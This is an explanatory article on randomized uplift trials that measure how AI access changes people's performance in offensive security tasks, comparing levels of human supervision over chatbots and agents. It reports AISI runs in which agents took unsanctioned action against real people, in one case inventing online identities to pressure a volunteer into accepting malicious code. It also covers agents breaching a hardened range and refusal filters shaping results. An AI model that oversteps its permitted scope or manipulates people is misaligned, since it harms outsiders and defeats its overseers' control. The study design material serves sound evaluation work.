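# Levels of human supervision as treatment conditions in AI hacking uplift trials

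## What a hacking uplift trial compares

A hacking uplift trial measures the effect of access to an AI system on people's performance in offensive security tasks, such as breaking into a computer network built for the trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, give AI to all but one of the groups, set everyone the same tasks and compare the results. The method comes from medicine, where randomized controlled trials are the standard way to test whether a treatment works. Researchers have since used it to study AI in biology, software development, legal work and cybersecurity.

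The treatment in an uplift trial is "AI access", which is less specific than a pill of known composition. It can mean a chatbot that explains a technique or a program that moves through the network while the participant watches.

### Uplift and the control arm

Uplift is the change in a person's performance caused by access to an AI system, measured against people without access. The change can be zero or negative. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies, and call the term a misnomer because not every study finds an improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for these trials, mostly uses the neutral "treatment effect" for the same reason. OpenAI has also used "uplift" for changes between versions of a model, with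 no human participants involved.

A person can attempt a challenge for the first time only once, either with AI or without it, so researchers compare groups. If participants chose their own group, those who picked the AI might already be more skilled or more motivated, and the comparison would mix those advantages with the effect of the AI. Researchers therefore assign participants at random to the set-ups, called conditions or arms, so that the people in each arm are similar on average.

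In the control arm, participants work without AI, usually with ordinary internet access. Uplift is measured against this arm, so the result depends on what its participants can use. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies allow the control group only basic internet search, while others provide human experts or alternative software. An AI might add little for people who have a good search engine but a lot for people who have only a printed manual. Some control participants also use AI despite the rules, since chatbots are easy to reach from any browser. One interviewee expected far more cheating than in drug trials, where the control group can rarely get hold of the drug. If the chatbot helps those who cheat, the trial will understate uplift.

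Researchers also cannot hide from participants whether they have AI. Those who have it may try harder as a result, while those who don't may give up early or work harder to prove a point. The estimate includes these reactions as well as the effect of the software itself.

### Reading an uplift estimate

Suppose a trial randomly assigns 100 novices to a control arm and 100 to an arm with AI. Each novice gets eight hours to work through an attack chain, a sequence of dependent steps that together make up an intrusion. Twenty people finish the chain in the control arm and 30 finish with AI, so the uplift is 30% minus 20%, or 10 percentage points. Researchers could also report that AI multiplied the completion rate by 1.5, but a rise from 2% to 3% gives the same ratio, so the ratio means little without the control arm's completion rate.

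Chance can change this difference considerably. Its standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100), or about 6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far on either side of the difference, from −2 to +22 points, so this imaginary trial could not rule out that the AI had no effect. With 1,000 people in each arm and the same percentages, the interval would be narrower, from 6 to 14 points.

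On a hard chain of steps, almost nobody may finish in either arm, and researchers then can't tell much from an uplift of zero about whether the AI helped people along the way. They can count completed steps instead. *Script Kiddie Uplift* reports a human study in which 38 novices made a total of 101 attempts at eight scenarios. Participants with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. But one step may take minutes and the next most of a day, so an average gain of one step can mean very different things on different tasks.

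Time taken is the easiest outcome to misread, because only people who finish have a finishing time. In the illustration, the 20 control finishers might need four hours on average. With AI, 20 people might finish in three hours, and ten more, who would otherwise have failed, in seven. The average among finishers in the AI arm is then 4.3 hours, longer than in the control arm even though the AI slowed nobody down. Counting every unfinished attempt as the full eight hours reverses the comparison, with averages of 7.2 hours without AI and 6.9 with it. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomized trial at the research organisation RAND, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report completion, early progress and time side by side, so readers can check one against another.

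### The test environment and the AI

The tasks come in two main forms. In a Capture the Flag exercise (CTF), solving a challenge reveals a secret string, the flag, which proves success and makes scoring easy and hard to dispute. A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for attack and defence exercises, and it tests whether someone can carry out many actions in sequence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, arranges the machines and vulnerabilities in its ranges into sequential attack chains that start from initial access to the network. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI began with public CTFs and moved to its own ranges because the CTFs were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly. The two forms overlap in practice, since a range can hide a flag at the end of its chain.

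Ranges also have limits. AISI has acknowledged that its own ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. In such a range, a participant who sets off many alerts can score as well as one who would have gone unnoticed in a real company's network.

The AI in a trial may be a chatbot, which answers in text, or an agent. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, read the output and choose the next command, often over hundreds of steps. Software called the harness gives the model its tools, memory and permission rules. One setting in the harness can determine whether the agent stops to ask before each command or carries on, so two arms of a trial may use the same model and tools but give participants quite different jobs.

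The interviews by Paskov and colleagues describe AI access as a bundle of model, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), safety filters and auxiliary tools. All of these are part of the treatment, and a provider may change any of them without telling the researchers. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity experiment, saw nominally the same model start refusing many more requests.

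Trials take place in closed environments because breaking into other people's systems without permission is a crime in most countries, and because researchers need every participant to face an identical target and need to know what counts as success. Agents can also act against people outside the trial, as became clear in July 2026. AISI was running agents on two cyber ranges with the developers' misuse filters switched off, and had deliberately left the open internet available, partly so that the agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* records that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

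No participants were directing those agents, and AISI's settings were unusually permissive. But the same problem is awkward to solve in an uplift trial, because people in every arm normally need the internet to look things up. The obvious solution is to allow internet access from the participant's browser but block it on the agent's machine. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access for agents each time.

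### Measuring people and measuring models

Unlike a capability evaluation, which measures a model, an uplift trial measures people. The two are easy to confuse because they often use the same challenges.

Amazon's safety testing of its Nova Premier model included a typical capability evaluation. The testers gave the model forty public CTF challenges, asked for the flag and scored the share it solved in a single response. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) also describes studies with human experts, which Amazon combined with the automated scores to judge whether the model was safe under the company's own framework. The automated part had no participants and no control arm, so it could show whether Nova Premier solved more challenges than its predecessor, but not whether a person with Nova Premier would do better than a person with a search engine.

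Capability evaluations have since become far more demanding. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built with no planted route for an attacker. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, broke through it in every completed run, and an older one failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but noted that a person steering the agent might improve the results.

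A person supervising an agent may help by noticing a dead end that it keeps returning to, or hurt by interrupting an approach that was about to work. With a chatbot, much of what the model could contribute may go unused because the participant asks the wrong question or cannot carry out the answer. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that complete newcomers to generative AI would probably show little uplift for this reason, but that the same people might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A model with a high capability score may therefore produce little or no uplift in a trial.

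### What "AI access" leaves open

A trial that reports the effect of "AI access" has tested one way of working with AI, and the result may not carry over to another. In RAND's trial, participants with 2025 chatbots almost never completed the harder challenges, whereas Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, completed each challenge in under an hour with a coding agent. The agent also ran on newer models, so the difference cannot all be attributed to the change in working method. Only a trial with several AI arms can measure how much of it is due to the method.

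Four conditions cover most of the ground:

- In chat-only advice, the AI answers in text and the participant carries out every action on the target.
- In per-action approval, an agent proposes each action and carries it out only after the participant agrees.
- In goal-level direction, the participant sets the goal and the agent acts without asking, while the participant may redirect it or take over.
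- In an unsupervised run, the agent receives no task-related human input between launch and end.

The treatment conditions differ in supervision level, meaning how much the participant decides, executes, reviews or can override while the AI works. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), a study of CTF competitions that allow AI, identifies a gap in research on how human involvement affects what "assistance" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists the AI's degree of autonomy among the things that earlier reporting frameworks give no guidance on documenting.

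The same guidelines give a template for stating a result, with slots for the population, the task, the AI condition, the effect and its uncertainty, the comparison and the period. If the AI arm of the imaginary trial above had used a chatbot, its result would be stated as: "Among novices attempting this attack chain, assignment to chat-only advice changed the completion rate by an estimated +10 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to +22) compared with internet access alone, over one eight-hour session." If "AI access" replaced "chat-only advice", a reader could not tell what the participants did during the session, even though the sentence would sound just as precise.

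### Who uses the results

AI developers use the results of these trials most directly. Several have published safety frameworks that tie how they handle a model to risk thresholds, and evidence of uplift helps them judge whether a model has crossed one. Whether they release a model, who gets access and how strict the misuse filters are can all depend on that evidence. Government institutes use trials to understand which attackers AI helps most, and AISI commissioned the RAND trial to learn about people below expert level.

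The EU AI Act mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations, but these evaluations need not involve human participants. Aguirre and colleagues recommend also requiring developers to report their models' potential uplift. If lawmakers adopted this recommendation without specifying which treatment condition to test, a developer could comply by running a chat-only trial of a model that most of its customers use as an agent.

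These decisions also stay in effect after the trials end. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse how well users exploit a model today with how well they would exploit it a few years after release. Users gain skill in that time, and they may also move from one condition to another, for instance when someone builds a harness for a model that its developer tested only as a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues warn that weak or poorly documented studies can create false confidence or lead to needlessly heavy obligations, and a result from the wrong condition could do either.

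## What changes when human supervision changes

A level of supervision combines several choices that researchers can make separately: who sets the goal, who plans the steps, who carries them out, who must approve an action, who may interrupt, and what the human sees and when. Two conditions may differ in one of these choices or in nearly all of them. The more that differ, the harder it is to tell which one caused a difference in results.

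### One task under four conditions

A small training range might have an outer machine, which the participant can access from the start, and an inner server that only the outer machine can reach. A file on the inner server contains the flag. The participant, the AI or both must discover the server, gain access to it and find the file.

Under chat-only advice, the participant works on the outer machine and tells the chatbot what is on the screen. The chatbot suggests a next step, and the participant decides whether to try it, types the command and reports the result. If the participant leaves out the one line of output that reveals the inner server, the chatbot has no other way to learn that the server exists.

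Under per-action approval, an agent reads the outer machine's output directly, shows the participant the next command it would run, and waits for them to accept or reject it. The participant no longer has to know how to write the command, but the agent cannot proceed while they are away.

Under goal-level direction, the participant writes an instruction such as "retrieve the file from the inner server", and the agent starts work at once. If the agent spends twenty minutes searching the outer machine for a file that isn't there, the participant can tell it to look elsewhere, or pause it and do the next step themselves, which is a takeover.

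An unsupervised run can start with the same instruction, model and tools as a supervised one, but the participant can't add anything until the run ends. If the agent keeps searching the outer machine until time runs out, the run fails.

| Choice | Chat-only advice | Per-action approval | Goal-level direction | Unsupervised run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the AI's goal | Participant | Participant | Participant, who may change it during the run | Participant, before launch only |
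| Who plans the steps | Participant, with suggestions from the AI | Agent, one proposed action at a time | Agent, unless the participant redirects it | Agent |
| Who acts on the target | Participant | Agent | Agent, or the participant during a takeover | Agent |
| Whose consent an action needs | The participant's, since they perform it | The participant's, every time | Nobody's | Nobody's |
| Who may interrupt the work | Participant | Participant, by withholding approval | Participant, at any time | Nobody working on the task |
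| What the participant sees | Everything on the target, as it happens | Each action before it happens, then its result | The agent's activity as it happens | The outcome, after the run |

Every agent condition also has a safety monitor, a member of the research team who may stop a run that leaves its permitted scope but may not help with the task.

Even two settings for each of the six choices would give 2⁶ = 64 possible set-ups. Many make no sense. For example, someone who performs every action has no agent's actions to approve. The four conditions are a selection from the many sensible set-ups that remain.

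The table records what each set-up permits, which may differ from what people do. A participant with a chatbot can ask for a complete plan and follow it to the letter, in which case the AI has done the planning. Someone who is allowed to take over may not notice when doing so would help. Some users misunderstand when they need to step in, according to research reviewed in *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026).

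The last row is also easy to get wrong. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that a user who delegates a task to an interactive hacking tool may set off many hidden steps, which weakens oversight even though a human is formally involved. If the agent in the range asks for permission to "explore the network" and then runs fifty commands, the participant has approved one action but seen almost none of the commands.

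### From ten levels of automation to six levels of driving

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the human makes the whole decision. At the next few levels, the computer offers options or recommends one. At level 5, it carries out its choice if the human approves, and at level 6, it goes ahead unless the human stops it in time. At level 7, the computer always tells the human afterwards what it did, at level 8 only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10, the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

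Per-action approval fits level 5 fairly closely. Goal-level direction doesn't fit any level as well, because a participant who can redirect the agent or take over the keyboard can do more than veto its actions. The scale also stops describing who makes a decision partway up and starts describing who finds out about it.

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the scale by type of work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They argued that a designer can automate each to a different degree. An agent in the range might survey the outer machine unaided while the participant chooses every move against the inner server, and a single number can't describe that arrangement. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the original levels more seriously than expected.

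The single scale remained in use anyway, most visibly for cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard from SAE International, has six levels, from no driving automation (Level 0) to full driving automation (Level 5). At Level 3, a "fallback-ready user" must be prepared to take over if the car requests it. At Level 4, the car can reach safety without that person, as long as it stays within the conditions it was built for. SAE International announced further clarification of this boundary with the 2021 revision, which suggests that readers had found it confusing. In the 2026 revision, Level 5 means automated driving under all conditions in which humans can drive. An unsupervised run requires much less, since the agent only has to work alone on the task it is given.

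The driving levels do draw attention to who starts a takeover. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapts them to AI agents in general. At her Level 3, the agent decides when to hand control back to a human, and at Level 4, it keeps control unless the human overrides it. Goal-level direction resembles Level 4 in this respect. If the agent in the range stopped to ask for help whenever it got stuck, even a participant who never monitored it would get the chance to rescue it, and the trial would no longer test goal-level direction. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* reports that who may switch automation on or off and which type of work it covers independently affect performance, workload and operators' awareness of the situation.

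### Five roles for the user

The most useful scale for trials of AI agents comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each of its five levels after the user's role. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It illustrates all five levels with the same model, the same tools and the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

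At the lowest level of agent autonomy, the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for parts of it. While the user browses, the agent might suggest search terms or summarise a page. It acts only when the user invokes it or approves a suggestion. Feng and colleagues place Microsoft Copilot at this level.

A user acting as a collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. The user edits the agent's draft plan directly and might keep the data analysis while delegating the reading. The two then work in parallel. If the agent gets stuck in an endless search for papers, the user can take over the search. Developers therefore have to build a way to pass control in both directions and a shared view of progress.

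When the user acts as a consultant, the agent plans and carries out most of the work and asks for the user's expertise and preferences, such as which literature to explore further. The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but cannot take over the work.

The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot continue, needs something such as a password, or is about to take a consequential action. It shows its plan without waiting for comments. Users may specify in advance what requires their approval. Feng and colleagues worry that people in this role will disengage and approve whatever the agent requests.

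An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, so the agent has to solve every problem on its own.

### Where the four conditions do not fit

A participant who gets only chat advice is closest to the operator role, since they stay in charge throughout. But an operator can hand the agent a subtask, such as listing the systems connected to the outer machine, whereas a chatbot cannot act on the range. Planning may also differ, because Feng and colleagues leave long-term planning to the operator, while a trial participant can get the whole plan from the chatbot.

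Per-action approval gives the participant far more to do than the approver role, despite the similar name. An approver might receive only one request, after the agent had explored the outer machine and before it entered the inner server. Under per-action approval, the participant would have agreed to every command up to that point. Feng and colleagues list approval before actions among the controls for an operator, so the operator role is a better match for consent. It doesn't match the planning, because the agent chooses what to propose. Per-action approval therefore combines an operator's control over actions with an agent that leads the work, as it does when the user is a consultant.

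Goal-level direction also combines features of several roles. The agent leads, as it does with a consultant, but the participant can take over, which a consultant cannot do. The agent doesn't have to stop before consequential actions, although it would with an approver. A trial report that labelled this arm "Level 3" would mislead anyone who looked up the level, because the participant's ability to take over is part of the treatment and Level 3 doesn't include it.

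The unsupervised run and the observer role are the closest match. Feng and colleagues give the user an off-switch, but in a trial the safety monitor holds it. Participants who could stop a run that was going badly and start another would influence the result by choosing which runs to continue.

None of the four conditions corresponds to the approver. A trial could add a fifth arm in which the agent asks for approval only before consequential actions, such as entering a new machine. The researchers would have to decide beforehand which actions count as consequential, and two teams with different lists would be testing different treatments.

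### Can a trial assign autonomy?

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability and its environment. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, and a less capable one can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day with nobody watching.

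Randomly assigning supervision levels depends on a model's autonomy being distinct from its ability. Researchers can give the same model to two groups and make it wait for approval in only one. They can't randomly give one model more ability, so if autonomy were the same as ability, they would need different models to compare supervision levels and couldn't separate the effect of supervision from that of the model.

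Others, such as Lassiter and Bent, define autonomy as an ability, namely an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. Both definitions are reasonable, but researchers can give an agent permission to work alone as a trial condition, whereas they can give it the ability to do so only through their choice of model.

An estimate of what human supervision does applies to a particular model on a particular task. Suppose researchers assign a weak model to run unsupervised in the two-machine range, and it repeats the same failed command for eight hours. The run followed its assigned condition, because nobody intervened, but researchers can learn little from it about supervision in general. Or suppose an older model retrieves the file in 0% of unsupervised runs and 20% of runs with goal-level direction, while a newer one retrieves it in 60% and 65%. Under the same two conditions, human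 direction adds 20 percentage points for the older model and 5 for the newer one.

Differences between models can be much larger than that. Happe and colleagues cite an autonomous hacking tool, cochise, whose success rate reportedly rose 16- to 25-fold with newer models. The contrast was even sharper on AISI's hardened network, which only the newer models breached. No human directed the agents in either case.

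An unsupervised condition is useful for a weak model only on tasks that the model sometimes completes alone. A score of zero still helps answer whether this model needs a person at all, but it is a poor basis for claims about how much supervision helps, and it will go out of date with the next model.

Separating design from capability is also harder for some of Feng and colleagues' roles than for others. An agent working with a consultant has to judge when advice would be useful, and one working with an approver has to judge which actions are consequential. The paper lists both as open problems. Hacking trials mostly avoid this difficulty because the harness can enforce their conditions without relying on the model's judgement.

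### Raising involvement until the agent succeeds

Capability benchmarks normally test an agent alone, so they don't measure how much help it would need to succeed. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to measure this. The evaluators choose a success threshold, T, and put a user on standby, who may be a person or another AI. In the first round, the agent works alone. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, the evaluators classify it as Level 5, the observer level.

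If the agent falls short of T, the user joins the next round, but only to approve or reject actions, as an approver would. If the agent fails again, the user also gives feedback, as a consultant would. The user's involvement rises by one level each round until the agent reaches T. The user records every intervention, and the evaluators use these logs to assign a level. An agent that needs an operator takes five rounds to classify. To save time, evaluators can start at the level they expect, then reduce the user's involvement after a success and increase it after a failure.

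On the range, the procedure might show that an agent fails alone, fails again with an approver, and retrieves the file once a consultant tells it that the route continues past the outer machine. This would be useful to know before a trial, because a task the agent always completes alone is too easy to show any benefit from supervision, and a task it fails even with a collaborator is probably too hard for any arm.

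However, an assisted evaluation can't replace the trial. It has no control arm or random assignment, and a human on standby may learn the range from one round to the next. Repeated attempts also make a lucky success more likely. For example, a hypothetical agent that solves a single task one time in five, whatever the user does, has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of at least one success in five rounds. In 20% of cases it would pass the first round and count as Level 5. In another 47% it would pass later, and its success would be wrongly attributed to the extra human involvement. A threshold set over many tasks would reduce the problem, but several runs at each level would be safer.

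The search also stops at the first success, so it cannot show whether more involvement would improve or worsen the result. Feng and colleagues accept that users can make things worse, for example when the information is too complex for them to follow.

Assisted evaluation partly conflicts with the definition of autonomy it is meant to serve. If autonomy is a design decision, replacing the model with a better one should not change the level. But the better model would probably need less help in an assisted evaluation and so receive a higher level. This is because the evaluation measures how much supervision an agent needs, which is different from the amount a trial assigns.

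### Scales written for security work

Security researchers have their own scales, and most of them mix what a system is permitted to do with what it is able to do. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) distinguishes manual, assisted, augmented and autonomous modes, and ties autonomy to independent decisions in unpredictable environments. *Cyber Autonomy* (2020) describes four phases of maturity for defensive systems. In the last phase, "full" autonomy, people devise strategies and software implements them automatically, which is closer to goal-level direction than to an unsupervised run.

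Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, is much stricter. He comes from robotics and separates automation, where a system executes predefined tasks, from autonomy, where it adapts to situations its designers did not foresee. His six levels run from no tools to full autonomy. At Level 2, an AI helps plan while the human executes, which describes chat-only advice well. At Level 3, the system can execute complete attack sequences in well-defined scenarios but needs people for unusual cases. At Level 4, it handles the whole security assessment with minimal intervention, and at Level 5 it needs no human under any conditions.

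The scale fits an attacker's work less well near the top. Mayoral-Vilches tabulates whether a system can plan, scan, exploit and mitigate on its own. Levels 3 and 4 in that table differ in mitigation, meaning countermeasures against the weaknesses found. Someone who wants the file on the inner server has no use for countermeasures. Levels 4 and 5 have identical entries in the table and differ in human oversight.

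His rule about oversight is still a good test of whether to call a system "autonomous". A system cannot be Level 5 if there is any point at which a human can veto it, and it is Level 3 at most if it requires a human to click. An agent that needs approval for each action therefore cannot pass Level 3, however capable it is. Even an unsupervised run falls short of Level 5, because the safety monitor can stop it. "Unsupervised" is the safer name for that condition, since it means only that nobody helped with the task.

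XBOW, a commercial AI system for finding security flaws, is harder to classify. Its makers described it as needing no human input, but their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them to HackerOne, a platform that pays for reports of vulnerabilities. Mayoral-Vilches counts the reviewers as part of the loop. In a trial, whether the review counts as supervision would depend on when the run ends. If the run ends when the agent produces a finding, the later review doesn't affect the condition. If success means a report that HackerOne accepts, the review takes place before the outcome is decided.

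Definitions for policymakers tend to start from what an AI system can do. RAND's *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) offers guiding questions for governments preparing for AI that can plan and execute offensive operations. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, from the think tank IAPS, concerns agents that can operate across the full attack lifecycle without meaningful human direction. Such a definition helps identify a dangerous system, but it doesn't specify what a trial participant should do. A report from another think tank, the Atlantic Council, comes closer by recommending standards for testing models across attack phases, actors and levels of autonomy.

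Happe and colleagues note that requiring human approval helps well-meaning operators prevent accidents but does not restrain malicious ones, who can approve the attack. Participants in an uplift trial stand in for attackers, so the approval arm tests how approval affects performance. A low score in that arm is not evidence that approval prompts would stop a real attacker.

### Do the levels form a single order?

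The four conditions are hard to rank from most to least supervised because moving from a chatbot to an agent under approval changes who acts on the target, while the later moves change who can stop or steer the agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a method for rating the risk of companies' AI agents, has three grades of autonomy that correspond closely to the three agent conditions: a human in the loop for every action, a human who can intervene while the agent acts, and no real-time oversight. Chat-only advice is not among these grades because the framework scores advisory systems on a separate dimension, the authority to act.

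Under a stricter test, one condition is more supervised than another if the participant has at least as much control on every row of the table of choices and more on at least one. Chat-only advice is then the most supervised condition and the unsupervised run the least, but per-action approval and goal-level direction can't be ranked against each other. With per-action approval, participants decide whether each action goes ahead but can't perform any themselves, while with goal-level direction they can take over but don't decide on each action. Researchers could make the two rankable by allowing takeovers in both arms, but this would make the approval condition less distinct.

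Even where levels of supervision can be ordered, performance need not follow that order. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment in which people did a simulated control task with different divisions of labour between human and computer. While the automation worked, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions, but when it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Performance was worse when human and computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

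The experiment predates language models by decades and used a control task rather than an intrusion. Still, shared planning could easily go wrong in the range if a participant keeps proposing routes through the outer machine after the agent has found a better one. Researchers who number their arms 1 to 4 and fit a straight line through the results assume that the arms have an order, which the definitions don't provide, and that the steps between them are equal, even though the conditions differ in kind.

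## Chat-only advice

Under chat-only advice, the AI answers in text and only the participant can act on the target. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a Meta study that used a nearly pure version of this condition. Participants had a terminal for the attack and a chatbot for advice. The chatbot was not connected to the hacking environment, but participants could copy and paste between the two.

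Chatbots have since gained features that make it harder to say what counts as chat-only advice. A workable rule is that the AI must not be able to act directly on the target or a copy of it.

### Hard cases

A chatbot that searches the web passes this test if it cannot reach the target, as on a closed range. Some CTF challenges run on public websites, though, and a chatbot that opens a link to the challenge sends requests to the target, so researchers need to block those addresses. Letting the chatbot search the rest of the web makes the comparison fairer, because control participants can search too.

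File upload also fits the chat-only condition, because uploading a log or a screenshot is a faster way of telling the chatbot what is on the screen. It can still affect the result. In the two-machine range, a participant who uploads the whole log will include the line that reveals the inner server, even if they don't know that it matters.

Many chatbots can run code in a sandbox, an isolated computer that belongs to the provider. If the target is a network, code in the sandbox can't reach it, and the chatbot can at most check that a script works before giving it to the participant. But in many CTF challenges the target is a file, such as an encrypted message. If the participant uploads the file, the chatbot can try one solution after another in the sandbox and read the results. It is then acting as an agent, even if the participant sees an ordinary chat window. For such challenges, researchers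 should switch the sandbox off or describe the arm as goal-level direction.

Whether a chatbot with security tools still counts as chat-only depends on what the tools can reach. A searchable library of hacking guides only improves its advice. A scanner that the chatbot can run against the range makes it an agent, and the agent condition it falls under depends on whether it asks before each scan.

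A participant who pastes every command without reading it is still in the chat-only condition, because the condition is defined by what the set-up permits, and the participant still performs each action and could do otherwise. In practice, this works like an agent with a slow, unreliable connection, since the participant may leave out some of the output or take a break. Researchers should record how often this happens but keep these participants in the analysis. Removing them would undo the random assignment, because people only start pasting blindly after they are given a chatbot.

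Some competitions have instead required people to use the AI. *CSAW*, a student security contest, ran a challenge in 2023 in which the solution had to come from a language model, with a transcript as proof. Contestants could look things up and use ordinary software, but they were not allowed to depend fully on their own security knowledge, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (2024). Such a contest measures what a model can do with human hints. Participants in an uplift trial should be free to ignore the chatbot, because the trial measures whether having it helps.

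Sperisen and colleagues point out that chatbots can also help non-technical users install a coding agent. A participant in a chat-only arm who does this and lets the agent act on the range is no longer getting only advice, so researchers need to restrict what participants can install, or at least log it.

### Meta's study of 62 volunteers

Researchers have compared chatbots with search engines since at least June 2023. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes an experiment that month in which participants played cyber war games with one or the other. Meta's study a year later had 62 employee volunteers, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff from other fields. Each spent an hour attacking a practice machine with a search engine, then an hour attacking a different machine with both a search engine and Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time.

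The novices completed 39 phases of the attack with the chatbot and 32 without it, an increase of 22%. The experts completed 6% fewer with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice got through all four phases in either hour. One experienced volunteer complained that the model "often decreased efficiency by trying to be more helpful than it needed to be".

Everyone used the chatbot in the second hour, so the novices' gain may have come from an hour of practice, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. They also suggest that some people ran short of time in the second hour, or hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because observers were collecting the output.

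### RAND's randomized trial

RAND's trial for AISI avoided the problem of practice by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, half of them in the control groups. The skill tiers ranged from novices to technical participants, some with a cybersecurity background. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

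Participants had eight hours to work on the challenges and used these models "as chatbots", according to Sperisen and colleagues. Chat-only advice is therefore the best description of the AI arm. RAND's summaries of the trial don't specify whether the chatbots could search the web, accept files or run code in a sandbox. The ability to run code matters most, because some tasks involved finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and a chatbot that could run a copy of the vulnerable program could have done part of that work itself.

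The tasks formed three end-to-end attack chains and covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and vulnerability discovery and exploitation. The estimated uplift in completing a chain was generally not statistically significant in any skill tier. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI.

On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI may be levelling skills, as other studies have found, but they call the evidence for higher uplift among novices limited. Their caution is justified because both estimates are uncertain, each comes from only part of the sample, and the 13-point gap between them is less certain than either.

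Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think that AI gave people a mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. This is plausible for a chatbot, which can explain what a tool is for much more easily than it can diagnose a failure on a machine it cannot access. But fewer people reach the later questions, so an effect there would be harder to detect.

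Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either, and comparing finishing times has the usual weakness of leaving out participants who didn't finish.

The developers' misuse filters also affected the result. Models refused queries from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured chat-only advice from filtered models, and someone with an unfiltered model of the same ability might have gained more.

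All five models RAND tested date from 2025, and newer models have broken through AISI's hardened network. RAND's estimates are still the best randomized evidence on chat-only advice in hacking, but attackers can now use better models than the ones it tested.

### How people used an assistant in a live competition

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of people competing in a 24-hour CTF on a university campus. The logs show what people did with the chatbot, which a completion rate doesn't. The researchers, from William & Mary and IBM, recruited 41 of the 95 competitors. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered a CTF. The 17 challenges were new, so neither the participants nor the models could have seen published solutions.

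Participants used CTFriend, a chat website that the researchers had built around three Claude models: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. The models could call tools on their own, but Tang and colleagues describe only one in detail, which searched a library of CTF documents. Participants ran the suggested commands and submitted the flags themselves. By the rule above, this is chat-only advice with a reference library, provided that none of the other tools could work on the challenges.

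All 41 participants had the assistant and chose how to use it, with no random assignment, so the study can describe their behaviour but cannot estimate uplift.

The logs contain 2,299 messages from 38 participants. Before the competition, 61% expected to refine solutions with the AI, 63% to ask it to check their ideas, and 41% to reject some of its suggestions. These three patterns had an average prevalence of 16% in the logs, compared with 38% for delegation. Most often, a participant pasted in the whole challenge and added something like "solve this".

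Most participants had said they preferred to understand commands and code before running them. Yet the median time between a suggestion from the assistant and a message containing the resulting output was 23 seconds. In that time the participant had to copy the command, run it and paste back the result, which left little time to read. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and concluded that participants were essentially an interface between the AI and the computer.

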